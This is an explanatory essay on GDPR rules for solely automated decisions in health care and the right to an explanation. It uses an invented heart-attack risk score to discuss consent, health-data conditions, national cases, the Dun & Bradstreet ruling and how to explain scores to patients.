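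The clinic must obtain consent before it calculates the score, so it has to ask every patient, including the many whose risk will turn out to be low. Suppose that 1,000 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have a risk of at least 20%. If 6,000 patients sign the consent form but only 400 of them are high-risk, the programme misses 600 of the people it was set up to find. This is realistic, because people who rarely see a doctor may also be less likely to return a form. But the form can also ask about smoking, which would fill the gap in the 60-year-old's record.

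A patient's consent is less certain to be freely given. Recital 43 advises against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the controller, particularly where the controller is a public authority. A patient who depends on the only hospital in the region may sign a consent form for fear of seeming difficult.

But the recital does not rule out consent for public bodies. It refers to all the circumstances of the specific situation, and declining a prevention programme is very different from declining surgery. Finland's supervisory authority named consent as one lawful basis for using software that searches patient records, and the Finnish draft on assessing the need for care relies on consent.

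Recital 42 states that consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment, so a good test is what happens to patients who refuse. Of the 10,000 patients above, 4,000 did not sign. If a nurse spends three minutes on each of their records, the work takes 200 hours, and those patients then have the same chance of an invitation as everyone else. If the clinic instead drops them from the programme, they lose that chance. The consent of the others is easier to defend if the patients who were dropped can still book a check-up themselves without waiting months.

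Under Article 7(4), it also matters whether a private clinic makes its service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. A clinic that refused to treat anyone who declined automated scoring would probably fail this test. A clinic would have a better argument if automated monitoring were the service itself, since a patient who did not want it could go elsewhere.

Patients can withdraw their consent at any time, and the clinic must make this as easy as giving it. Invitations already sent remain lawful, but the clinic has to stop the yearly recalculation for that patient. The clinic therefore needs a way to care for patients without the automated decision, even if everyone consents at the start.

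### The extra condition for health data

Whichever exception the clinic uses, Article 22(4) also requires explicit consent to the use of health data or a substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g). Hospitals normally rely instead on the health care ground in Article 9(2)(h), which applies only if someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible for the data. That ground probably allows the clinic to calculate the score for a doctor to use, but not to let software decide who gets a letter.

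The recitals do not explain why Article 22(4) leaves this ground out. One plausible reason is that Article 9(2)(h) relies on health professionals, while an Article 22 decision is by definition one in which no professional takes a meaningful part. Hospital staff must keep patients' data confidential, but that duty does not protect a patient from an incorrect score.

Article 22(4) also omits the grounds for protecting the vital interests of a person who cannot consent and for public health measures, such as those against epidemics. If a hospital used software alone to decide to move an unconscious patient to a ward with less monitoring, it could not rely on either ground, and the patient could not consent. Unless a law authorised such automated transfers, a doctor would have to make the decision.

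A single statute can serve as the basis for both ordinary care and substantial public interest, but for the latter, Article 9(2)(g) also requires it to be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection, and contain suitable and specific safeguards. Preventing heart attacks and strokes is very likely a substantial public interest, but the government would find it harder to show that automated decisions are necessary for that purpose. In a small clinic, a nurse could review the records in 200 hours. The argument for necessity is much more credible in a region with 500,000 adults, where review at three minutes per record would take 25,000 hours, about a year's work for 12 or 13 people.

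Recital 35 counts information about "disease risk" as health data, so a predicted risk of heart attack is health data even if a clinic calculates it from a date of birth alone. The clinic would therefore not avoid Article 22(4) by removing blood pressure, diabetes and smoking from the formula and leaving only age.

With the other inputs at zero, the invented score reaches 5% at just over 61 years. A clinic that invites everyone with a risk of at least 5% based on age alone therefore invites the same people as one that invites everyone aged 62 or over. A court might well treat the two programmes alike. The clinic should use the age limit, which is easier to explain and does not put a disease risk in anybody's file.

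The invented score therefore has these routes if the clinic or authority wants to send its letters without human review:

| Exception | Public health authority | Private clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Usually unavailable, as there is no contract | Only if human review is impractical, and only with explicit consent to the use of health data |
| Authorising law | Needs an express law that serves a substantial public interest and contains the safeguards | The same, and the law must also apply to private clinics |
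| Explicit consent | Possible if patients who refuse lose nothing important | Possible if the clinic does not make unrelated care depend on it |

The contract route offers the private clinic almost no advantage. The clinic would have to prove that the automated decision is necessary for the contract and then ask for explicit consent anyway, so it may as well ask patients to consent to both the decision and the use of their health data. One form can do this if it clearly describes both.

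### The fines in Friuli Venezia Giulia

A public authority can also break the law before Article 22 applies. On 15 December 2022, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined three health authorities in the north-eastern region of Friuli Venezia Giulia (Friuli Occidentale, Friuli Centrale and Giuliano Isontina) €55,000 each. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, the three had used algorithms and patients' data to create profiles showing who was at risk of complications from COVID-19, so that they could identify suitable tests and treatments in good time.

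The database lists the same breaches for all three authorities. They broke the GDPR's rules on lawful, fair and transparent processing (Article 5(1)(a)), health data (Article 9), informing patients (Article 14) and impact assessments (Article 35). They also breached Article 2-sexies of the Italian privacy code, which sets out when substantial public interest can justify using health data.

The GDPR Enforcement Tracker classifies the cases under insufficient legal basis, and Article 22 is not on the list. The cases therefore do not show that ranking patients by risk is an automated decision, or how much a doctor would have to do to keep it from being one.

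The lawyers Van Quathem and Mele, of Covington & Burling, describe the system differently. They say the hospitals used artificial intelligence to sort patients into risk groups and then gave them a priority class on waiting lists. If so, there would have been a good argument for applying Article 22 as well, because a patient's place on a waiting list affects when they receive care. But the Garante could find the processing unlawful without settling that point, because the authorities had no sufficient basis for creating the profiles.

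The fines seem defensible, even though the authorities were trying to protect vulnerable people during a pandemic and preventive medicine is one of the purposes in Article 9(2)(h). A patient who sees a doctor expects that doctor to read the record, but few would expect a regional authority to run an algorithm over everybody's records and rank them. The authorities made this worse by failing to inform patients. An impact assessment might have revealed the problem before anyone calculated a score.

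Van Quathem and Mele report that the Garante also ordered the hospitals to erase all the data they had obtained through the unlawful processing. For a health authority, this can matter more than the €55,000 fine. If the invented clinic received such an order, it would have to delete the 16.8% and every other score, and could no longer use them to decide whom to invite.

The Italian cases also show that a clinic needs a legal basis for scoring its patients even if human review takes the scoring outside Article 22. In Italy, a public body that scores its whole population without their consent would be unwise to assume that its general task of providing care is a sufficient legal basis.

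### Germany's law on health risk searches

Since March 2024, Section 25b of Book V of Germany's Social Code has allowed health and long-term care insurers to analyse data they already hold to find certain health risks early. GKV-Spitzenverband's *Erste Erkenntnisse zur datengestützten Erkennung individueller Gesundheitsrisiken* (2026), an overview by the national association of statutory health insurers, gives examples such as missed vaccinations, missed screening appointments and possible risks from medicines. According to Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg (2025), a consumer advice centre, insurers may also look for signs of cancer and rare diseases, and may use algorithms or artificial intelligence to do so.

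Insurers do not need consent for these searches, but they must stay within the purposes listed in the law, tell insured people about a planned analysis, and respect their right to object. Germany's federal supervisor of social insurers, the Bundesamt für Soziale Sicherung (2025), recommends informing people through several channels, such as the insurer's website, its members' magazine and notices in its branches. An insurer does not have to ensure that the information reaches each person.

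This arrangement avoids the problem of missing consent forms because people who do nothing remain in the search. But people who never read the magazine are unlikely to use their right to object. Because silence is not explicit consent, an insurer that wanted to base Article 22 decisions on these searches would need the law to satisfy both Article 22(2)(b) and the substantial public interest condition.

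The right to object would not be enough for that, because it only lets a person stop the analysis. The Court of Justice also requires a way to get a human review and contest the result. Someone whom the search has wrongly passed over wants the insurer to correct the data and look again, which an objection would not achieve.

However, not every search under section 25b leads to an Article 22 decision, because overlooking a missed vaccination usually matters far less to a patient than overlooking signs of cancer.

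Insurers are also likely to miss people because they use billing data, which doctors, pharmacies and hospitals create to get paid. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg warns that this data can be incomplete, out of date or wrong, and advises anyone who receives a risk notice to discuss it with a doctor.

Missing data can change the invented score considerably. Billing data might include the 60-year-old's diabetes diagnosis but no blood pressure reading or smoking status. If the insurer's software fills in a pressure of 120, the log-odds are −6.0 + 3.0 + 0.8 = −2.2, a risk of 10.0%. The clinic, which knows the pressure is 150, gets 16.8%, or 28.9% if the patient smokes. An insurer with a 20% threshold would wrongly leave out this patient if they smoke, and would not notice the mistake.

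The current list of purposes does not name heart disease, but a German draft law would let insurers search for cardiovascular disease without consent. The G-BA, the committee that decides which treatments statutory health insurance covers, commented on the proposal in May 2026 (G-BA, 2026). A score for heart attacks and strokes would fit the proposed purpose well, but a private prevention clinic could not rely on the provision, which covers only insurers.

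In the same comments, G-BA proposed wording for the neighbouring section 25a, under which people receive invitations to organised screening. Each invitation would come with understandable information about the benefits and risks of the examination, how the programme processes and protects personal data, who is responsible, and how to object. A programme that selects people by risk would also have to inform the people it does not invite.

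### The proposal to reword Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed text, a decision "may be" based solely on automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. This wording would replace the current opening, which gives a person the right not to be subject to such a decision.

EDRi objected that this would weaken the prohibition. The new wording can also be read as a prohibition, since "only where" excludes everything outside the exceptions. But the Court of Justice based its "prohibition in principle" on the existing text, so companies could use the change to reopen a question the Court has settled.

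The Commission's other amendment, which would have a clearer effect, would let a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposal to earlier court cases. They argue that in the Uber case, the company could have called its automated fraud detection necessary even if staff could have made the same decisions.

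The private clinic would benefit in the same way. A nurse's ability to review 2,000 records in 200 hours would no longer be enough by itself to show that the automated decision was unnecessary. But the Commission proposed to replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, which leaves the restriction on health data in the fourth unchanged. The clinic would still need each patient's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest, so the change would help it far less than it would help Uber or a bank.

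Patients might notice the proposed changes to the right of access more. Turki explains that a controller could resist a request made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A clinic might try the same argument against a patient who wanted to know why they weren't sent an invitation before their heart attack and was considering a claim for compensation. It would be hard to separate that patient's two reasons for asking.

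Member states moved away from parts of the proposal in 2026. Their first compromise text appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By 21 May, however, a further draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), had rewritten the article. This version returns to the language of a right not to be subject to an automated decision. It moves the three exceptions into the first paragraph and the restriction on health data into the third, with the same two conditions as today.

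For access requests, the May draft also refers to an "abusive intention" that the controller can demonstrate, which would be difficult when a patient just wants to understand a score. The draft would exempt some controllers with simple, low-risk activities from informing people under Article 13, but not those that take Article 22 decisions. A small clinic with automated invitations would therefore still have to inform its patients.

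*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors failed to agree on a negotiating position on 7 October. They adopted one two weeks later, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The European Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to consider and has not yet adopted its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Negotiations between Parliament and the member states can start only after that, so a health authority that wants to automate its invitations in the meantime has to base its plans on the current Article 22.

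## What the right to an explanation requires

A clinic with a lawful basis for its automated invitations must still explain them. For almost nine years after the EU adopted the GDPR, lawyers disagreed about whether the "meaningful information" owed to patients includes the reasons for one person's result.

The answer matters to the patient whose risk score is 16.8%. A general description would only have to state that the clinic considers age, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes and invites everyone who scores 20% or higher. The patient needs an explanation of their own result to learn that their record contains nothing about smoking.

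### The dispute of 2017

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a "right to explanation" of algorithmic decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining a specific decision, which a controller can do only after making it. The duties in Articles 13 and 14 usually arise before any decision, so they can cover only the general kind of explanation. Wachter and her co-authors read Article 15 the same way and called the result a limited "right to be informed".

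Wachter and colleagues also relied on the GDPR's drafting history to conclude that legislators had deliberately left a right to an explanation out of the binding text. In 2013, the European Parliament proposed including this right in the article on automated decisions. The final article does not contain it, and the words appear only in recital 71, which is not binding.

Selbst and Powles replied later in 2017, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, that Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. In their view, information is meaningful only if a person without technical training can understand and use it. For example, someone who has been turned down should be able to tell whether they have a discrimination claim. They accepted that some technologies might be unable to meet this standard, in which case controllers could not lawfully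 use them for such decisions.

The drafting history is strong evidence that Parliament lost an argument over what is now Article 22, but much weaker evidence of what "meaningful information" means in Article 15.

The two kinds of explanation are also harder to separate for simple scores. Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that someone who fully knows a simple linear model can, in principle, predict a specific decision. But suppose the 60-year-old smokes and has the clinic's complete formula. They would calculate 28.9% and expect a letter. They couldn't learn from the formula that no letter came because their smoking field is blank.

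### A refused phone contract

The Court of Justice settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency appealed to the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more, but it lost in October 2019. By then it had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, even though the operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month.

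The 2019 judgment was final, but CK received no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, thought the agency had already done enough. CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out what the agency should hand over and appointed an expert to help.

The expert listed the minimum disclosures: CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check that this information was true, the agency would also have to list other scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. According to Advocate General Richard de la Tour's opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases, with the people identifiable.

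In 2022, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required this level of detail in an explanation. After deciding the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice asked whether the Vienna court still needed an answer. It did, because the SCHUFA judgment had not settled how detailed an explanation must be.

### How the Court found a right to an explanation

The Court began with the wording of Article 15(1)(h), which differs between languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to "useful" information, the Romanian to "relevant" information, and the Spanish and Polish emphasise its importance. The English "meaningful" can suggest that the information is both understandable and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a controller cannot choose the least demanding one. It also read "logic" broadly, to cover the procedure and principles by which the controller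 uses personal data to reach a specific result.

It also held that Article 12's requirement of concise, intelligible information applies to explanations of automated decisions. An accurate explanation is therefore not enough if the person cannot follow it.

Finally, the Court considered the purpose of the information. Someone subject to an automated decision has the right to express their point of view and contest the decision, but cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court referred to recital 71 and concluded in paragraph 57 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

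The legal researcher Ljubiša Metikoš (2025) points out in *Dun & Bradstreet en het recht op een uitleg* that the Court rejected the position of Wachter and her co-authors by including the result. The Court did not discuss the drafting history, and it used recital 71 only to interpret Article 15. Wachter and colleagues had accepted that recitals can resolve ambiguities, and had foreseen that a later court might recognise a right to an explanation among the safeguards of Article 22(3). The Court instead found the right in Article 15, one of the provisions Selbst and Powles had relied on.

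### What is enough, and what is not

The Court held that a controller cannot answer a request by just sending the person a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because that would be neither concise nor easy to understand. Under paragraph 61, however complex the processing is, the controller must still explain it so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

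According to paragraph 62, the national court in a case like CK's could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the clinic's patient, this kind of counterfactual explanation could be a single sentence: "If your record had shown that you smoke, your risk would have been above 20% and we would have invited you."

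The Court said only that one counterfactual "could" be enough, and it left the decision to the court in Vienna. *Going beyond computer says no* (Tilburg Law Review, 2026) argues that the Court left open what counts as meaningful. The article looks to computer science and US standards bodies for more concrete guidelines.

The Court did not go through the expert's list item by item either, but its reasoning and the Advocate General's opinion give some idea of what CK can expect.

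| What the expert wanted CK to receive | Equivalent in the invented score | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Her personal data | Age, blood pressure, diabetes, blank smoking field | She can obtain the data and must be able to understand which of them the agency used |
| The formula | Starting value and four weights | Not enough by itself; the Advocate General thought the agency need not disclose it |
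| Her value for each factor | +3.0 for age, +0.6 for blood pressure and so on | Not decided; the Advocate General wanted an explanation of the weighting |
| Ranges that receive the same value | None, as every year of age counts | Not decided |
| Other people's scores | Other patients' scores | Any protected data in the explanation go to the authority or court first |

The Court said little about weighting. Paragraph 61 of the judgment requires the person to understand which data the controller used, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the addition fits the judgment, which describes a right to an explanation of how the controller used the data to reach a result. A patient who is told only that the clinic considered their age and blood pressure knows which data it used, but not why their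 score fell short of 20%.

The Court also held that the explanation must describe what the controller "actually applied". If the agency had used one profile to advise the phone operator and sent CK a different one, it would have to give her the one it used and explain why the two differ.

A hospital could make the same mistake without meaning to. Suppose the clinic scores the 60-year-old in March and sends no letter. In May a doctor records that the patient smokes, and in June the patient asks for an explanation. If the clinic recalculates the score from the current record, it will report 28.9%, and the patient will be as baffled as CK was. To explain the March result, the clinic has to keep the data and the version of the formula it used.

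Richard de la Tour also cites a point from the Court's earlier case law that closely fits this patient's case. When information about a person results from an empty field, the person needs to know the context to understand it. The clinic should therefore explain that nobody had recorded whether the patient smokes and that the formula treats a blank field as "no", instead of telling them that smoking contributed zero to the score.

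### Trade secrets and a hospital's purchased model

Under Austrian law, people such as CK generally had no right of access if it would compromise a trade secret of the controller or a third party. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a member state to decide the outcome in advance with such a rule, because the competing interests have to be weighed in each case.

EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court. The authority or court then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see, a decision the controller can no longer make alone. Under recital 63, the person must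 still receive some information.

Suppose a hospital has bought the invented score from a company that keeps the weights secret, and uses it to decide automatically whom to invite. The patient asks why they received no letter. The hospital can give most of the answer without revealing anything about the company's formula. The age, blood pressure and diagnosis come from the patient's own record, and the hospital chose the 20% threshold. The patient's score of 16.8% is information about them, and they can ask for it too.

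The hospital can give a counterfactual explanation without knowing the weights, by entering the same record with smoking changed to "yes" and seeing how the score changes, provided its contract allows this. Richard de la Tour expected that explanations would rarely infringe trade secrets, because controllers do not have to disclose the algorithm.

However, a short formula is harder to protect than a long one. If the hospital tells the patient that smoking would have raised the score from 16.8% to 28.9%, anyone who knows that the formula adds up log-odds can convert the two percentages to −1.6 and −0.9 and work out that smoking adds 0.7. The formula contains only five unknown numbers, so five well-chosen results would reveal all of it. The hospital can largely avoid this by telling the patient that smoking would have taken them past 20%, without giving the new percentage, which still lets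 the patient know which entry to correct.

If a patient suspects that the software miscalculated the score, it is harder to avoid disclosing the secret weights, because an official cannot check the calculation without either having them or testing the program. A hospital that claims the weights are secret must give them to the authority or court, but it may never have had them. Its contract with the company should therefore cover disclosure to an authority or court as well as to the hospital. The company should find this easier to accept because the authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy.

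For a neural network with millions of parameters, an official would learn more from access to the working program than from a list of its weights. The official could run the patient's record through the program, then change one entry and run it again to see whether the score changes.

### The Dutch draft guidance

On 21 April 2026, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published draft guidance on the right to an explanation, in an attempt to turn the Court's principles into instructions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the draft requires two explanations, much like the two that academics argued about in 2017.

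Organisations must always give a general explanation without waiting for a request, usually before the decision. It covers the categories of personal data the organisation may use and how much weight the factors carry overall. The clinic could put the explanation in the notice announcing its programme.

Controllers must give a specific explanation on request, in principle within a month. It must include the personal data that influenced the decision, the essential elements of the algorithm, and how the data relate to the outcome. The essential elements include the weight of each factor in the particular decision and any intermediate steps, such as a score or category. The patient at 16.8% risk would therefore learn the score, even though it was only an intermediate step in the clinic's decision not to send a letter.

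This goes further than what the Court expressly required, particularly on weighting. It could also produce the kind of long description that the Court rejected. The authority's solution is to divide the explanation into layers. The first covers the decision, what it means for the person, their rights, and which data mattered most. People who want more can click through to a fuller account. A patient who only wants to know how to get an appointment can stop after the first layer, while their doctor might read on.

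The draft also cites an Amsterdam court that found "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear. A clinic that tells a patient "your smoking status may have affected your score" has not explained anything, because it knows whether the smoking field was blank.

According to PPC Land (2026), the authority sorts models by how easily people can explain them. Its example of an easily explained model predicts house prices in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. The model is linear, meaning that equal changes in the input produce equal changes in the result. It is also monotone, because a larger house never gets a lower price, and it has few interacting factors.

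The invented score should also count as easy, since the authority includes small regression models in this group. The score has only four inputs, and higher blood pressure always raises it. But it is linear only in log-odds, so a hospital that copied the Groningen style of explanation and gave every patient the same figure for how many percentage points diabetes adds would mislead most of them.

Opaque models are at the other end, and the authority sees no technique yet that sufficiently explains their automated decisions. Before using such a model, an organisation must find out whether it will be able to meet its duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) gives large neural networks as an example and concludes that organisations using them for automated decisions are unlikely to comply. Selbst and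 Powles had been prepared to accept this consequence. The draft would not stop a doctor from using an opaque model for advice, because it covers only solely automated decisions.

An organisation cannot solve the problem by asking a language model to explain its own output. PPC Land reports the authority's example of a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and then adds that 3 times 3 is 9. That is a good reason to believe the answer, but it does not describe how the model produced it.

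The authority accepts that organisations may sometimes limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or to stop people from manipulating the system. They must point to a concrete risk, still explain as much as they can, and tell the person that something has been left out and why. The clinic might worry that patients will falsely claim to smoke to get an appointment. That would be a weak reason to leave smoking out of the explanation, since a nurse can ask about it at the check-up, and a few unnecessary appointments do less harm than failing to invite real smokers.

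The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. The authority had presented the draft at a conference workshop a few days earlier. CPDP's notice for the workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, gave the publication date as "later this year", but no final version appears to have come out by early December. Dutch hospitals can use the draft to see what the authority is likely to expect, though the details may change.

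### A hollow victory?

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, Metikoš (2025), a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people like CK because they have won the right to an explanation, but the Court has excluded the technical information they would need to assess the system independently.

The controller writes the explanation and has an interest in avoiding trouble. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, fears that organisations will use explanations to calm people instead of helping them challenge a decision. Complex models make this easier because different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same model. Metikoš argues that the GDPR provides "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation", and would prefer organisations to use simpler models for important decisions.

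That last claim goes too far. The Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so a false explanation does not meet the requirement. The Court also told Dun & Bradstreet to account for any difference between the score the company sent CK and the one on which the refusal was based. But Metikoš is right that a person may be unable to tell that an explanation is false.

Suppose a second patient is also 60, with diabetes and a blood pressure of 150, and the record does show that this patient smokes. The correct score is 28.9%, but a fault makes the clinic's software use a blood pressure of 120, which lowers the score to 18.2%, so the patient gets no letter. A member of staff looks at the record and explains in good faith that the clinic considered the patient's age, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes and that the score was below 20%. This explanation sounds correct, but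 the patient could have found the error in a minute with the formula and a calculator.

A counterfactual explanation might also reveal it, but only if the clinic runs the software again instead of relying on the manual. The clinic would then find that raising this patient's blood pressure to 170 does not change the score, which should worry a doctor. So the method suggested in paragraph 62 can test a system as well as describe it, provided the controller uses the real system and reports the results even if they are embarrassing.

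The best evidence that such explanations can help people is a Finnish case that the Dutch authority cites, according to PPC Land. A man asked why his loan application had been automatically rejected, and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He could see from this that something was wrong without knowing the formula. Metikoš also accepts that people can still learn the main factors in their profile and how different facts would have changed the result, and considers the right to an explanation important for that reason.

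If someone needs to go further, the authority or court can examine material that the controller will not show them, and a court may pass on all or part of it. This is an advantage over the old Austrian rule, under which a trade secret could end the matter, but it depends on someone having a reason to complain. CK had one because her excellent score contradicted the refusal. The second patient, who had a plausible explanation and a score of 18.2%, probably would not.

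The judgment does not prevent a clinic from offering more than the minimum. Richard de la Tour thought controllers could volunteer technical details as long as they also explained them. A public health authority that developed its own score would have little reason to keep five numbers secret. If it published them with a worked example, patients could ask their doctor to check the result, and researchers could test the formula.

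Metikoš also objects that the process could take too long. Supervisory authorities already have too much to do, and a controller can stall by claiming a trade secret and waiting for an official to weigh the interests. Metikoš suspects that only the most determined and patient people will get their explanation. If Richard de la Tour is right that most explanations reveal no secrets, such claims should be rare, and an authority could quickly deal with those that are obviously unfounded. But the Court set no deadline for weighing the interests.

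CK's own case gives Metikoš some support. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in her favour and the ruling of the Court of Justice, after which the case went back to the court in Vienna. If the 60-year-old had to wait that long for an explanation, the clinic's yearly recalculation would have led to an invitation before the explanation arrived.

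## Explaining a risk score to a patient

When the 60-year-old asks why no invitation came, the clinic could send the formula, describe the score in general terms, show what each factor contributed, or say what would have changed the result. The patient needs to understand the explanation and be able to use it to find mistakes, and some of these explanations are much better for one purpose than the other.

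### The formula

The score's formula is the most complete explanation and lets a patient check the arithmetic, but few patients know what log-odds are. The Court of Justice has also held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation by itself.

The clinic could convert the formula into points that a patient can add up without a calculator. If one point stands for 0.1 on the log-odds scale, every two years of age count for one point, as does every 5 units of systolic pressure above 120. Diabetes counts for 8 points and smoking for 7. The patient has 30 points for age, 6 for blood pressure and 8 for diabetes, a total of 44, and invitations start at just over 46. The patient can then see that the 7 points for smoking would have been enough for an invitation.

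Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested explanations of two simple models on 200 people. One was a logistic regression, the same type of formula as the invented score. Participants understood a description of the model's structure less well than a display of each factor's importance, but they were less likely to read things into it that it did not contain. People who misread the explanations tended to be overconfident. A patient who works through the formula may therefore form fewer wrong ideas than one who glances at a chart.

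### A general description

The clinic could instead name only the four factors and the 20% threshold. Almost anyone could understand that description, but every patient would get the same one, so nobody could use it to find an error in their own record.

Even as a general description, it has too little detail. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a fine that Sweden's data protection authority imposed on Klarna Bank in March 2022. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data behind its automated credit decisions but did not explain which circumstances would always lead to a refusal. By that standard, the clinic should add something like: "If you do not smoke, do not have diabetes and have a blood pressure of 120, we will not invite you before you are 93." This follows from the formula, and it might persuade a healthy 80-year-old to book a check-up instead of waiting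 for an invitation.

### What each factor contributed

A more personal explanation shows how much each factor contributes to the patient's result. This requires a reference person, because a blood pressure of 150 is only high compared with some other value. Here, the reference person is a 50-year-old non-smoker with a blood pressure of 120 and no diabetes. Their log-odds are −3.5, a risk of 2.9%. The patient's log-odds are 1.9 higher. In the formula, age contributes 0.5 of that difference, blood pressure 0.6 and diabetes 0.8.

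Patients who think in numbers think in percentages, and there is more than one way to convert each factor's contribution to the risk score into percentages. The best-known method is SHAP, which comes from game theory. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares the predicted risk to a debt, with SHAP calculating how much of it each factor added.

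Ten more years of age add 1.8 percentage points to the reference person's risk, but 5.9 points to the risk of someone who already has diabetes and a blood pressure of 150. SHAP averages age's contribution over every order of adding the factors, which gives 3.7 points. A simpler method, Occlusion-1, resets one factor at a time to its reference value and measures how far the risk falls.

| Factor | Log-odds | SHAP (percentage points) | One factor at a time (percentage points) |
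|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60 instead of 50 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Blood pressure 150 instead of 120 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Diabetes | 0.8 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Smoking (not recorded) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 13.9 | 21.2 |

All the figures are correct, and the three methods rank the factors in the same order. But only the SHAP column adds up to the difference between 2.9% and 16.8%. The last column adds up to more than the patient's entire risk, because each figure includes the extra effect that factor has in someone who also has the others.

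The effect of age on the score also depends on the choice of reference person. If the reference person were 70, the patient's age would lower the score by 0.5 instead of raising it. An explanation of the score is therefore incomplete unless the clinic says who the patient is being compared with.

The blank smoking field is the bigger problem. It contributes zero to the score, so a chart of the most important factors would probably leave it out, although it is the one thing the patient needs to know about.

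In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested these two methods on QCancer, a regression tool that predicts cancer risk. They showed participants only the six largest of 15 factors. One of their fictitious patients, a 65-year-old woman, had a predicted risk of 31.9%. The method that changes one factor at a time attributed 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age and 22.1 to indigestion. These three add up to 81.6 points, more than twice her predicted risk.

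Participants from the general public and from medical schools reported understanding and trusting the one-at-a-time explanations more than SHAP. But when the researchers separated content from format, the one-at-a-time explanations did better than the SHAP charts only when written as sentences, not when shown as a chart. The clinic should probably write a sentence about each factor and not worry too much about which method produced the figures.

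Contributions may still help a patient who does not fully understand them. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, participants called a SHAP chart confusing and potentially misleading. But one thought customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, because they would know where to inquire further. The 60-year-old could inquire about blood pressure in this way, but not about a smoking field that the chart omits.

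### What would have brought an invitation

A counterfactual explanation starts from the threshold for an invitation, which is about 0.21 above the patient's log-odds. Each unit of blood pressure adds 0.02 to the log-odds, so the patient would have qualified with a reading of 161, which gives a risk of 20.1%. Each year of age adds 0.05, so the patient would have qualified at 65, with a risk of 20.6%.

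In credit, this kind of explanation usually shows people how to get a better result. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on how people reason about alternatives, gives the example of a bank customer who would have received a loan if they had asked for $2,000 less. That customer can reapply for the smaller amount. The clinic's patient learns only that the clinic would have invited someone older or sicker, which they can hardly act on. A patient who took it as advice might stop taking their blood pressure tablets before the next measurement.

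The same thing happens with real models. *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease* shows a counterfactual for a patient the model rated as low risk. One of the changes that would change the rating to high risk is an increase in age from 0.2 to 0.6 standard deviations, a form in which few patients would recognise their own age.

*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) lists three purposes that Wachter and co-authors proposed for counterfactual explanations: to explain a decision, to give people grounds to contest it, and to show them how to reverse it. The third makes little sense when a patient would have to become more ill to get an appointment, but the second still applies. If the record wrongly says that the patient does not smoke, the counterfactual shows that this entry kept their score at 16.8% instead of 28.9%. A patient whose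 home blood pressure monitor usually shows 165 will see from the figure of 161 that a new measurement could change the outcome.

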